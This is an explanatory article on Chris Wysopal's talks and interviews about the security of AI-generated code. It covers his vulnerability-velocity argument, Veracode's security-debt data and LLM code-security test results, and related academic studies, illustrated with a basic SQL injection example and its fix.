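# Chris Wysopal's talks and interviews on AI and application security

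## Who is Chris Wysopal, and where has he spoken about AI-written code?

Chris Wysopal (born 1965) is an American security researcher and a co-founder of Veracode, a company in Burlington, Massachusetts, that sells tools for finding and fixing flaws in software. He has worked on software security since the 1990s, first in a Boston hacker group, then at a consultancy, then at Veracode. Since 2023 he has given talks and interviews, and lately written articles, about code produced with the help of large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code that can write both. He repeatedly argues that these tools make developers faster without making their code safer.

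### From the L0pht to Veracode

Wysopal earned a degree in computer and systems engineering from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in 1987. He joined L0pht Heavy Industries in 1992, according to *Chris Wysopal*, his speaker page for the developer conference WeAreDevelopers. The L0pht (pronounced "loft") was a group of hackers who looked for security flaws in other people's software and published what they found. In Strike Graph's *AI Coding Hype vs Reality* (2025), an episode of the podcast Secure Talk, Wysopal said the group got its rooms from some members' wives, who had started a hat-making business in a light manufacturing building. They had too much space, so they gave half to their husbands. The hackers took over the rest after the hat business closed.

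Under the handle Weld Pond, Wysopal built a Windows version of netcat, a tool for sending and receiving data over a network, and worked on L0phtCrack, a program for cracking Windows passwords. He also published warnings about flaws in Microsoft Windows and in several web server products.

On 19 May 1998, Wysopal and six other L0pht members testified before the US Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs about weak computer security in government. They said they could bring down the internet in 30 minutes. Strike Graph's introduction wrongly credits that warning to Wysopal alone. He still tells the story to audiences. In *The transformative impact of GenAI for software development*, a 2024 conference talk of about 25 minutes, he spent roughly the first six minutes on how he got from the Senate hearing to Veracode.

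The security consultancy @stake absorbed the L0pht around the start of 2000. Wysopal managed its research group and later became its vice president of research and development. In 2002, he and Steve Christey of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, proposed a standard procedure for researchers to report flaws to software makers. They sent it to an internet standards body, which rejected it as outside its remit, but an industry group later based its own guidelines on it. Symantec bought @stake in 2004.

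Wysopal and Christien Rioux founded Veracode in 2006, and Wysopal served as its chief technology officer (CTO) for most of the next two decades. The company has changed hands several times since 2017. Its last valuation, in March 2022, was $2.5 billion, according to Metacast's *Veracode* (2024), the listing for a podcast interview with him.

Veracode (2024) announced Wysopal's current job, chief security evangelist, on 28 August 2024, the same day Jens Wessling took over as CTO. Wysopal therefore gave his main conference talks of 2024 as Veracode's CTO and has made his later statements as its public advocate. *The Upsides and Downsides of LLM-Generated Code*, SC Media's notes for a January 2026 podcast, still lists him as CTO.

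### A vulnerability, from discovery to debt

A vulnerability, or security flaw, is a mistake in software that an attacker could exploit. Application security is the practice of finding, fixing and preventing such mistakes.

Database queries make a good example, and Wysopal uses them himself. On Secure Talk he described a developer who can't remember how to do some routine job and types a request to an AI tool: "I need a SQL query here." SQL is the language in which programs put questions to a database. Suppose an online shop lets customers look up their orders by email address, and the program builds its query by pasting in whatever the customer typed:

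`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '[customer's text]'`

With an ordinary address this works. But a visitor can type `' OR '1'='1` into the box instead, and the database then receives:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'`

One always equals one, so the condition is true for every row in the table and the visitor gets everybody's orders. This attack, called SQL injection, works because the program didn't check the input and the database couldn't distinguish the visitor's text from the programmer's instructions. In cross-site scripting, a related attack, a program inserts unchecked text into a web page and the next visitor's browser runs it as code.

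Both mistakes belong to the "injection" category of the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of the most serious categories of web application vulnerability. The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project maintains the list. A program with no vulnerabilities in these ten categories can still be insecure.

The shop's program works. It compiles, it passes any test that uses a normal email address, and customers see their orders. Someone has to go looking for the flaw, and one way is static analysis, the automated inspection of a program's code for vulnerabilities without running it. The tool marks every place where outside data enters the program (here, the search box) and every place where such data could do harm (here, the database query), then traces the routes between them. If the customer's text can reach the query without any step that makes it harmless, the tool reports the line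 and the type of flaw. A tool may miss a real flaw because it loses track of data that passes through many functions, or raise a false alarm because it fails to recognise a sound safeguard.

Remediation means fixing a vulnerability after someone has found it. In the shop's case the repair is short:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?`

The program now sends the customer's text separately to fill the question mark, and the database treats it only as a value to search for. Typing in the earlier trick returns nothing because no customer has that email address.

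A developer who knows the pattern can make the edit in a minute, but many don't know it. Wysopal said on Secure Talk that developers have trouble fixing flaws even after a tool has pointed them out. Somebody also has to confirm that the report is real, test the change and release the new version. Until then, the shop stays open to attack.

If that takes long enough, the flaw becomes security debt. Wysopal and the security researcher Dan Geer wrote a magazine column about the idea in 2013. Veracode now defines security debt as any known vulnerability left unfixed for more than a year, and its *OpenAI's Cyber Threat Warning* puts the share of organisations with such debt at 82% in 2026. Flaws like the shop's contribute a good deal to it. Veracode's *Why AI Changes Everything About Software Risk* groups SQL injection and cross-site scripting under "improper input validation" and reports that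 organisations need over 13 months to fix half the flaws of that kind, so more than half are still open after a year. Because the definition covers only known vulnerabilities, a company that never inspects its code has no security debt by this count, however bad the code is.

### His commercial interest

Veracode sells static analysis and Veracode Fix, which uses an LLM to repair the vulnerabilities that static analysis finds. If companies believe that AI is producing flawed code faster than their staff can check and fix it, they have a reason to buy both. Veracode announced in August 2024 that in his new role Wysopal would "influence and advocate for Veracode's products and services". Since 2025, much of the evidence he cites has been Veracode's own, including a large test of AI models that used the company's static analysis tool to determine which code was vulnerable. Wysopal was open about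 this on Secure Talk, where he said that much of the work was meant for customers who already use that tool. His claims may still be right, but they need checking against results from people who don't sell products to fix the problem.

### The record, 2023 to 2026

The earliest dated items are from autumn 2023. Veracode (2023) launched a video podcast, *The Tech Evolution*, with a conversation between Wysopal and Brian Roche, then the company's chief product officer and later its chief executive. That December, CVision International's *The Promising Future of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), the programme for a Washington dinner for security chiefs, listed his talk on the risks of using generative AI to write code.

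Most of his 2024 appearances were versions of one talk. He gave it at the WeAreDevelopers World Congress, where he also shared a session with Helmut Reisinger and Johannes Steger, and then at Black Hat USA, a large security conference in Las Vegas. The Black Hat version was titled "From HAL to HALT: Thwarting Skynet's Siblings in the GenAI Coding Era", after the rogue computers of two film series. An LLM wrote that title, according to Dark Reading's *News Desk 2024* (2024), an interview filmed at the conference. The abstract, which appears in tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024*, opens with a phrase that is also in the title of the WeAreDevelopers talk. *From HAL to HALT* (2024), from the security conference SecTor, has the same abstract.

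Wysopal gave his Black Hat talk on 7 August 2024, three weeks before he changed jobs. I inferred the date from TechTarget's *Veracode highlights security risks of GenAI coding tools* (2024), which puts the talk on a Wednesday, and Mitchell (2024), who reported on it on Thursday 8 August in *Code security leader says artificial intelligence mimics human errors*. Tanium's *Can We Really Ignore GenAI's Vulnerable Code* (2024), a print interview, previewed the talk. A later print interview, CRN's *GenAI Risks To Software Security On The Rise*, gives his new title.

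In 2025 he spoke at the RSA Conference, the security industry's big San Francisco gathering, to Techstrong TV's *Cybersecurity Insights with Chris Wysopal* (2025). AI was only one subject among several there. His interviews from later in the year lean heavily on a single piece of research, Veracode's test of more than 100 LLMs. Besides Secure Talk they include:

- CyberScoop's *Veracode's Chris Wysopal on the security issues with AI code development*, an episode of the podcast Safe Mode
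- *AI Code Insecurity*, an episode of the SECURITY.COM podcast with the hosts Dan Mellinger and Paul Miller
- SecuritySenses' *When AI writes code, who fixes the flaws?* (2025), the listing for a Veracode video

Application Security Weekly's *The Upsides and Downsides of LLM-Generated Code* (2026), episode 364, is dated 6 January 2026 in the podcast's feed. In March, Wysopal moderated a panel at that year's RSA Conference, with Dave Aitel of OpenAI among the speakers, and he wrote about it in Veracode's *What RSAC 2026 Actually Told Us About Your Security Debt* (2026). He also published two opinion articles on the same theme, *AI-generated code has made security debt a governance problem* in CyberScoop and *Why AI coding is widening the software security gap* (2026) on the technology site TechRadar.

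| Date | Appearance | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2023 | Veracode video podcast | AI's effect on software development and its security |
| 5 December 2023 | CVision International dinner, Washington | Risks of AI-written code; AI in security tools |
| 2024 | Wysopal's talk at WeAreDevelopers World Congress | Generative AI in software development and what it means for security |
| 2024 | Joint session at the same congress, listed by WeAreDevelopers | Digital threats in the age of AI |
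| Summer 2024 | Tanium interview | Preview of the Black Hat talk |
| 7 August 2024 | Black Hat USA talk, reported by TechTarget | Security of AI-generated code |
| August 2024 | Dark Reading interview | Whether generative AI can write secure code |
| 2024 | SecTor talk | Repeat of the Black Hat talk |
| 2024, after 28 August | CRN interview | Security costs of AI coding tools |
| 30 April 2025 | Techstrong TV interview, RSA Conference | Software security trends, AI coding, Veracode's Risk Manager product |
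| 9 September 2025 | Secure Talk podcast, from Strike Graph | Veracode's test of AI models |
| 2025 | Safe Mode podcast, from CyberScoop | The same test; training data |
| 2025 | SECURITY.COM podcast, *AI Code Insecurity* | The same test; automated remediation |
| 18 November 2025 | Veracode video, listed by SecuritySenses | Who fixes the flaws in AI-written code |
| 6 January 2026 | Application Security Weekly, episode 364 | Drawbacks of LLM-written code; adapting application security |
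| March 2026 | RSA Conference panel, described by Veracode | Generative AI in software development |
| 2026 | Article in CyberScoop | Security debt and the governance of AI-written code |
| 19 October 2026 | Wysopal's article in TechRadar | AI coding and the software security gap |

Wysopal's own wording is easiest to find in the 2026 articles and the Secure Talk transcript. Elsewhere, reporters and hosts often relay what he said, and details change. Secure Talk host Justin Beals told listeners that AI models produce vulnerabilities at a rate "exactly matching" that of humans, but Wysopal said "very similar" later in the same episode. TechTarget described two studies in the Black Hat talk as Veracode's, but the slides, which carry Veracode's copyright line, credit the matching figures to New York University and Wuhan University.

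## Why does he say faster coding creates more security risk?

Wysopal argues that even if an AI tool makes no more mistakes than a person for the same amount of code, a company is worse off when the tool writes faster, because it has more mistakes to fix in the same period. He made this argument at Black Hat in August 2024 and has repeated it since, assuming larger speed-ups as the tools improved.

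### The argument in "From HAL to HALT"

One of the talk's slides has the whole argument in four lines. Code reuse goes down. Code velocity, the amount of code a team writes per unit of time, goes up. Vulnerability density, the number of vulnerabilities per unit of code, stays similar. The result is "increased vulnerability velocity", his 2024 term for the number of new vulnerabilities produced per unit of time. As a formula:

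new flaws per month = code written per month × vulnerability density

The line about reuse presumably means that developers now generate code they would once have imported from a library. Wysopal seems to have dropped this point later. On Strike Graph's podcast in September 2025, he grouped LLMs with open-source packages and copying from Stack Overflow as ways to avoid writing code yourself. The line about density is based on academic studies and, since 2025, on Veracode's own tests of AI models.

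His best illustration comes from the summer 2024 interview with Tanium. Even if AI-written code had half the vulnerability density, he said, a company would have a bigger problem if each developer produced three times as much of it. He gave only the ratios. Suppose a team writes 100,000 lines a month, with one flaw in every 1,000 lines:

- Before AI: 100,000 lines × 1 flaw per 1,000 lines = 100 new flaws a month
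- With AI: 300,000 lines × 0.5 flaws per 1,000 lines = 150 new flaws a month

To keep the number of new flaws steady, a team that doubles its code output must halve its flaw density, and a team that produces five times as much code must cut it by 80%. Recent progress is small by that standard. Veracode (2026) reported in October that AI models' average security pass rate had reached 62%, up from 55% in a post earlier that year, *AI Coding Tools Are Creating a Security Gap We Must Close Immediately*. Failures therefore fell from 45% of test tasks to 38%. If real code improved to the same degree, writing 18% more of it would cancel the gain.

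Wysopal's estimates of how much AI speeds up coding are rough, and he doesn't say how anyone measured them. In August 2024 he told the Black Hat audience that developers with AI help could write about 50% more code, according to SC Media (2024). Dark Reading's summary of its interview with him that month gives a range of 30% to 50%. By September 2025 he was saying "1.5x or 2x", and he warned that the figure could reach 5x in another year. The "3-5x" in the Secure Talk show notes isn't his, and the host gave the example of a team going from 100 flaws a quarter to 300. Veracode's *AI, Application Security, and the Illusion of Control*, a first-person blog post from 2026, describes a hypothetical team producing ten times more code. Wysopal probably wrote the post, since much of its wording reappears in his signed article for CyberScoop.

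### Adding the repairs

More new flaws do no lasting harm if a company fixes them as they come. Wysopal's answer is that companies were falling behind before AI arrived. He told Tanium that they already found more flaws in human-written code than they could fix, and that AI would "amplify that problem". Suppose, then, that the same team can fix 80 flaws a month and no more:

| Output | Density | New flaws a month | Fixed a month | Added to the backlog in a year |
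|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Unchanged | 100 | 80 | 240 |
| 1.5 times | Unchanged | 150 | 80 | 840 |
| 3 times | Half | 150 | 80 | 840 |
| 2 times | Unchanged | 200 | 80 | 1,440 |
| 5 times | Unchanged | 500 | 80 | 5,040 |

In the second row, the team creates 50% more flaws, but its backlog grows three and a half times as fast. The backlog grows by the number of new flaws minus the number repaired, so a modest rise in new flaws can make it grow much faster.

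Assuming a fixed repair capacity is pessimistic, though. Veracode usually measures repairs as a share of open flaws, and a team that fixes 10% of its open flaws each month fixes more as its backlog grows. If AI raised the number of new flaws from 100 to 150 a month, that team's backlog would rise from about 1,000 to about 1,500 and then level off. The severity of the problem Wysopal describes depends on whether companies put more people or tools onto repairs as the backlog grows.

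### How fast companies fix flaws

For data on how quickly flaws get fixed, he relies on *State of Software Security*, Veracode's yearly report on flaws in the applications it scans. According to SC Media, he said in the 2024 talk that only about 20% of applications had more than 10% of their flaws fixed per month on average. He told TechTarget that week, "We see security bugs just build up."

The next spring he was more optimistic. On 28 April 2025, at the RSA Conference, he and Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict at Columbia University, gave a talk called "Secure by Design: Are We Winning?" According to his account in Veracode's *RSAC Conference 2025* (2025), the yearly count of vulnerabilities with confirmed attacks had levelled off at about 125. The share of applications free of OWASP Top 10 flaws had improved by 1% a year from 2010 to 2020 and by 4% a year over the next five years,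 which include the first years of AI coding tools. If writing code faster with the same density of flaws had already been the main influence, that share should have fallen, since more code means more chances for a flaw. Either the effect was still small or better practice outweighed it.

The time companies took to fix flaws, however, was "stuck", especially at large enterprises. Wysopal and Healey proposed that companies set aside enough capacity to fix 10% of their open flaws every month, an idea they borrowed from lean manufacturing. They advised teams that couldn't manage this to prioritize flaws by severity and by how easily an attacker could exploit them. The target is demanding for most companies, but its effect is modest. If a team fixes a random 10% of its open flaws each month, about 28% of any month's new flaws are still open a year later and become security debt.

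The actual share is about 42%, according to Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), which draws on 1.6 million applications. The report puts the median organisation's monthly fixing at around 10% of flaws. Its chart of individual applications runs lower, with a middle value of 4.4%. Compared with a year earlier, the results were mixed:

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with security debt | 74% | 82% |
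| Organisations with critical security debt (severe and highly exploitable) | 50% | 60% |
| Applications with security debt | 42% | 49% |
| High-risk flaws, as a share of all flaws | 8.3% | 11.3% |
| Applications with an OWASP Top 10 flaw | 48% | 50% |
| Applications with any flaw | 80% | 78% |
| Applications with a high-severity flaw | 56% | 51% |
| Time to fix half of all flaws | 252 days | 243 days |

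The fourth row shows Veracode's headline figure, a 36% increase in high-risk vulnerabilities. This figure reflects a change in the mix of flaws, which can worsen simply because companies fix minor ones. The growth in security debt is harder to dismiss, because repairs got slightly faster that year. Petri's *High‑Risk Vulnerabilities Surge, Deepening Security Debt for IT Teams* (2026) quoted Wysopal as saying of the report that software development had sped up so much that "the pace of flaw creation is outstripping the current capacity for remediation".

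None of this isolates AI as a cause, because Veracode can't tell which code came from an AI tool. Veracode says in its report that AI's role was "not explicitly measured in the data". In one chapter it suggests that AI coding tools may be responsible for the high-risk surge, but in a later summary it calls the cause "likely supply chain related". Third-party code, mostly open-source components, accounts for 66% of critical debt, and a company's own developers didn't write that code, with or without AI.

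Timing is also a difficulty, because a flaw counts as debt only after a year. The debt in a report that Veracode (2026) announced on 24 February 2026 therefore comes from flaws found by early 2025, and very little of it can come from the coding agents that spread later that year. Better detection also adds to known debt, even when no one writes new code. Wysopal made a related point in 2026 about AI tools that find old flaws: "Years of latent technical debt are now being surfaced in months."

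### Productivity, layoffs and vibe coding

Wysopal doesn't want developers to give up AI coding tools. "I love GenAI," he said in the Black Hat talk, and he doubted anyone would go back to coding without it. In his 2026 CyberScoop article, he calls the productivity gains "undeniable".

On Secure Talk, Wysopal found it "a little strange" that so many companies were responding to these gains by laying off developers. A hiring freeze made more sense to him. He said a company could write twice as much software with its current staff, and one that halved its staff and kept its output the same might find that its competitors had doubled theirs. He also thought some AI projects might look like failures only because they were meant to eliminate jobs. For example, a customer support team can improve with AI and still disappoint a manager who wanted to halve the team.

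This business advice is in tension with his security argument. By his formula, a company that halves its developers and keeps output steady creates no more flaws than before, though it has fewer people to fix them. A company that follows his advice and doubles its output also doubles its new flaws, unless flaw density falls. He would answer, as he said earlier in the same interview, that the company must speed up testing and repair at the same time.

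He is firmer about vibe coding, in which someone describes a program in plain language and lets the AI write all of it. Professional developers do this to see how far the tools will go. It scares him when people who took one programming class in college, or none, do the same, because "who's going to test and fix their vulnerabilities?" In the table's terms, their repair capacity is zero. He thinks vibe coding is fine for a program that runs on your own computer, and has used it that way himself for jobs like making a chart. But he asked listeners not to put personal data in such a program and connect it to the internet.

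Beals, the host, described a login page he had asked an AI tool to build, which signed him in as the previous user no matter what name he typed. "It functionally worked," Wysopal said. "It let you log in." A professional tester would have tried a second account, which a beginner might well not do. Wysopal said people have to tell the AI what it must never do, such as let a bank customer withdraw a negative amount, because they can't assume it will avoid these things on its own.

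### Do developers really produce more?

Two 2026 studies measured the speed-up that Wysopal had estimated. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, and merging adds it to the main program.

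The company reached that point in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The typical request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of code rose faster than the number of requests. After allowing for changes that affected everybody at the company, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.46 times to AI use. The firm had unlimited AI budgets, and they treat the figure as an upper bound for the industry. Wysopal's "1.5x or 2x" looks like a fair guess for such a company, and perhaps a high one for others.

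The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, didn't rise, which is encouraging about bugs that break something. But it is weak evidence about security, because a flaw like the online shop's breaks nothing, so nobody has a reason to undo the change. He and colleagues warn that their quality measures miss defects and incidents, and they didn't scan the code for vulnerabilities.

Even reverts fit Wysopal's arithmetic. At the usage levels of April 2026, reverts per developer had grown 1.4 times and all pull requests 1.8 times, so the number of changes that went wrong each month rose even though their share fell.

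The study supports him most strongly on reviewers' capacity. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end. The study can't show whether they catch vulnerabilities as well as an attentive colleague would.

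The gain was large in code repositories created since 2022 (44%) but small, possibly zero, in older ones. His Black Hat slides describe a "honeymoon phase" in which young applications pick up fewer new flaws. If AI adds most of its code to young applications, the number of new flaws may grow more slowly than output, which would soften his conclusion.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised coding activity, measured in saved changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the rise to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Output rose much less, with projects up 50% and releases up 30%, according to Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, MIT Sloan's report on the study.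 The 180% and 30% figures may not cover quite the same tools, because the researchers did not calculate the effect on releases of agents that work alone.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human bottlenecks. People still have to review, test and release the software, and AI is a poor substitute for them in that work. App stores gained new apps after early 2025, but total downloads didn't rise.

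This weakens the speed premise as Wysopal usually states it. Attackers can't reach a flaw in code that never leaves a developer's machine, so a company's exposure depends on what it releases. If each release had as much code as before, with as many flaws per line, a 30% rise in releases would put 30% more flaws into use, well below the 50% he assumed in 2024. But releases may have gotten larger, as pull requests did at He's company, and the study doesn't measure lines per release or vulnerabilities. The flat downloads also limit the harm, since many of the new apps have hardly any users. Still, the small internet-facing programs that worry him can cause trouble even if they hold only a few hundred people's personal data.

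### From vulnerability velocity to risk velocity

Vulnerability velocity measures only how fast flaws arrive. A team with 150 new flaws a month gets the same score whether it fixes 80 flaws that month or 160, even though its backlog grows in the first case and shrinks in the second. Wysopal did address fixing in 2024, when he told Tanium that companies needed fast tools to fix flaws as well as to find them.

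In 2026 he began promoting risk velocity instead. His CyberScoop article defines it as how quickly an organisation creates software risks and how quickly it can reduce or eliminate them. The *Illusion of Control* post calls it the most important metric in application security, ahead of the number of vulnerabilities.

The new term suits companies better because they are unlikely to tell developers to slow down but can pay for faster repairs, including the automated kind that Veracode sells. It also shifts attention from the number of flaws to their severity, since the article tells leaders to judge success by how fast they reduce critical risk. Neither piece gives a unit, or a rule for how many minor flaws equal a critical one. A company would need to choose both before it could track its risk velocity from quarter to quarter, and companies that chose differently couldn't compare results.

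## How secure is AI-written code in the studies he cites?

Wysopal's arithmetic depends on AI tools making about as many mistakes per line as people do. His evidence comes from four academic studies of early tools and from Veracode's tests of newer models. Veracode chose each task because it gave the model a chance to write vulnerable code, so its failure rates don't measure how much of all AI-written code is vulnerable.

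### The four academic studies

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues at New York University gave GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, 89 programming scenarios and had it write many programs for each. About 41% of the 1,689 programs were vulnerable. The scenarios were mostly based on a list of dangerous software weaknesses, so this study also tested risky kinds of code.

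SC Media reported the result as AI-written code being "41% more likely to contain security vulnerabilities". That claim isn't on Wysopal's slide, and the study can't support it because it had no human-written versions of the same programs for comparison. If people's code were vulnerable 40% of the time, "41% more likely" would mean AI-written code was vulnerable 56% of the time. The claim would also undercut Wysopal's point that vulnerability density stays similar.

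In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot Generated Code in GitHub* (2023), Fu, Liang and colleagues at Wuhan University examined 435 snippets that developers had kept, published and labelled as Copilot's work. They found weaknesses in 36%. A later version covered 733 snippets and found lower shares, 29.5% for Python and 24.2% for JavaScript.

The Stanford study is the only one of the four with a human comparison group. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave security-related programming tasks to 47 people, some of whom had an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. People who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their requests produced fewer vulnerabilities.

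The Purdue study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024), put 517 questions from programmers to ChatGPT and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. Participants sometimes preferred the wrong answers, which supports Wysopal's warning about overconfidence. But the study didn't examine security, so it provides no evidence about vulnerability density.

### Veracode's 80 tasks

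For Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025), researchers wrote 80 short functions, removed part of each, and left a comment describing what the missing lines should do. In one Python example, the model has to write a query that fetches a user's record from a database, and it can use either the unsafe or the safe form from the online shop example. Both versions work, and the prompt doesn't mention security.

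The tasks cover four languages and four types of flaw, with five tasks for each combination. The flaws are SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography (such as an outdated encryption method), and log injection, in which an attacker forges an entry in the program's log by entering text that contains a line break. More than 100 models did the tasks, and Veracode's static analysis tool then checked each completion that compiled.

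The models introduced a vulnerability in 45% of tasks. They did so in about 72% of Java tasks, compared with 38% to 45% in Python, JavaScript and C#. Results varied even more by type of flaw. Models avoided the flaw in 80% of SQL injection tasks and 86% of cryptography tasks, but in only 14% of cross-site scripting tasks and 12% of log injection tasks.

On Strike Graph's podcast in September 2025, Wysopal said another result interested him more than the 45%. Two years earlier, only about half of the completions were syntactically correct, meaning they followed the language's grammar. By early 2025, 95% were, while security had stayed flat.

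Veracode's marketing overstates these results. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) says "nearly half of all AI-generated code" contains known vulnerabilities, but much of an ordinary program doesn't involve database queries or web pages. Wysopal was more precise in Veracode's July press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), where he said models were failing on "nearly half of all tasks where security is needed".

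### Why the models write flawed code

Wysopal mainly blames the training data. AI companies train coding models on open-source software, which anyone can publish. The Linux kernel gets close scrutiny, he said on the podcast, but "Joe's website generator" doesn't. He also blames the code's age, telling the Black Hat audience in 2024 that "open source ages like milk." Veracode offers a similar explanation for Java, saying that the language came out before people recognized SQL injection as a vulnerability, so there are a lot of unsafe examples online.

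Wysopal's theory is that syntax improved because AI companies compile projects before training on them and throw out those that fail. Veracode's simpler explanation is that developers rarely publish code that doesn't compile, so stronger models learn correct syntax from published code. If Wysopal is right, companies could filter training code for security in the same way, and he thinks that would work.

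Training data can't be the whole explanation, though. In Veracode's October 2025 tests, GPT-5 passed 70% of tasks and GPT-5-chat, a version that doesn't reason through a problem before answering, passed 52%. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what went into each, but both presumably learned from much the same public code. Veracode suggests that the reasoning works like an internal code review, or that OpenAI tuned these models on security problems. Its spring update adds that companies train models to write code that passes functional tests, which insecure programs usually pass too.

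Wysopal's other explanation is that some flaws depend on distant parts of a program. A safely written query prevents SQL injection wherever the data came from. Cross-site scripting is harder to prevent because the programmer has to know what earlier functions have done to the text. A program should neutralise a visitor's text before putting it on a web page, but doing so twice can garble a name like O'Brien.

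Veracode's tasks show the model a single function, so it has "no way of determining" this, as Veracode concedes in its 2025 report. The low scores therefore measure what a model does without that information, not whether it could trace the data given the whole program. A careful programmer might still neutralise the text to be safe.

The design also helps explain why so many models score just above 50%. Cross-site scripting and log injection make up half the tasks, so a model that handled every query and cryptography task perfectly but failed the rest would score exactly 50%.

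### Did training on AI-written code make models worse?

According to SC Media, Wysopal said in 2024 that flawed AI-written code would enter the training data of later models and raise their vulnerability rates. He expected this feedback loop to eventually leave the models producing gibberish.

The idea had some support at the time. Two weeks before his talk, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which showed models degrading when each generation was trained on the previous one's output. But Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that keeping the original human data alongside the generated data prevented the collapse.

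His prediction hasn't come true so far. AI now writes about half of all committed code in organisations that use it, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, and pass rates have stayed level or risen. The 2025 report described cross-site scripting and log injection as apparently getting worse, but later averages show no decline. AI-written code may still be holding models back a little while better training makes up for it, but these tests can't separate the two effects.

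### From 55% to 62%

| Results | Average security pass rate | Best model | SQL injection | Cryptography | Cross-site scripting | Log injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 55% | Not ranked | 80% | 86% | 14% | 12% |
| Spring 2026 | 55% | GPT-5 reasoning models, 70–72% | 82% | 86% | 15% | 13% |
| July 2026 | 56% | GPT-5.5, 68% | 83% | 87% | 15% | 12% |
| October 2026 | 62% | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, 73% | 84% | 87% | 18% | 13% |

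Veracode's October press release wrongly describes the two leaders as "breaking the previous high of 68%", since the company had already reported higher scores. In November 2025, Veracode (2025) announced that GPT-5 Mini had reached 72%, "the highest recorded to date", and a Veracode article from May 2026 still credited the GPT-5 reasoning models with 70% to 72%. The 68% was GPT-5.5's score, the highest of the 11 models tested for July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol surpassed that with 70% in August, according to Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn't a Uniformly Safer Model*.

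The record rose by one point in a year, from 72% to 73%, on a test of 80 tasks where each task is worth 1.25 points. The larger change was that other companies caught up with OpenAI. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 49% in October 2025, and Opus 5.5 scored 73% a year later.

The rise in the average is harder to interpret. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that Veracode tested 18 models in October and 11 in July, so some of the gain may come from a stronger selection of models. The July figure of 56% also covers more than 100 models tested since the programme began, while October's 62% matches the average of the 18 new scores. The 20 recent models that Veracode listed in October 2025 are a fairer comparison. They averaged 57%, which makes the gain about five points in a year.

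Vonk also couldn't reconcile the results for the four flaw types with the headline figures. In October the four types averaged 50.4%, while the headline figure was 62%. The 2025 report has a smaller gap, with an average of 48% and a headline figure of 55%. Each type has 20 tasks, so the average and the headline figure should be close. The October breakdown may include older models, but Vonk found no published explanation. Based on the breakdown alone, results have improved by about two and a half points since July 2025, mostly in cross-site scripting and SQL injection.

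Vonk attributes models' recent improvement at preventing cross-site scripting to the simple habit of choosing a function that displays text safely over one that runs it as code. Log injection has no such standard replacement, and models have hardly improved at preventing it. According to Vonk, Wysopal made a similar point to TechTarget, saying that a model has to know which inputs come from users and where those inputs go, and that the gains don't yet prove it does.

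An 18% rise in code output would cancel the improvement in the headline average, but the choice of model matters more. Switching from an average 2025 model to one of October's leading models would cut a team's failure rate from 45% to 27%, so the team could write two-thirds more code without producing more flaws. That would be enough to offset the 1.46-fold rise in pull requests that He and colleagues attributed to AI, if the requests hadn't also grown longer. Both calculations assume that the tasks reflect the code companies ship.

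### Problems with the measurements

Veracode checked the code with a tool it sells. Wysopal called it "our Oracle" on the podcast and acknowledged that a model might create a vulnerability the tool couldn't find. A pass means only that the tool didn't find the flaw the task was designed to test for. The code could have a different flaw, or might not do what the comment described, since Veracode didn't test whether it worked. The researchers checked a small sample by hand and found that secure but useless code was extremely rare.

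The tool can also wrongly flag safe code. Veracode says the tool follows data between functions but is "not flow sensitive or path sensitive", meaning that it doesn't fully account for the order of statements or which branches of a program can run. Code that rejects dangerous input before using it might therefore still fail. Veracode says it chose four types of flaw that its tool detects very accurately, so that nobody had to review the results by hand. That accuracy would be easier to trust if an outside team checked even a few hundred completions.

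Small differences between models mean little with so few tasks. Veracode emphasized GPT-5.6 Sol's gain in Python from 70% to 85%, but with 20 Python tasks, that is a difference of three tasks, assuming one attempt at each. The gain in cross-site scripting from 50% to 60% is two tasks.

### Do people do any better?

Wysopal said on the podcast that the 45% failure rate was "very similar to a human level of vulnerability creation". Veracode did not give its test to people, though. The company has plenty of data on customers' software, but its report on the state of software security gives the share of applications with at least one flaw. That share can't be compared with failures per task, because a large application can have thousands of functions and is counted if even one of them has a flaw.

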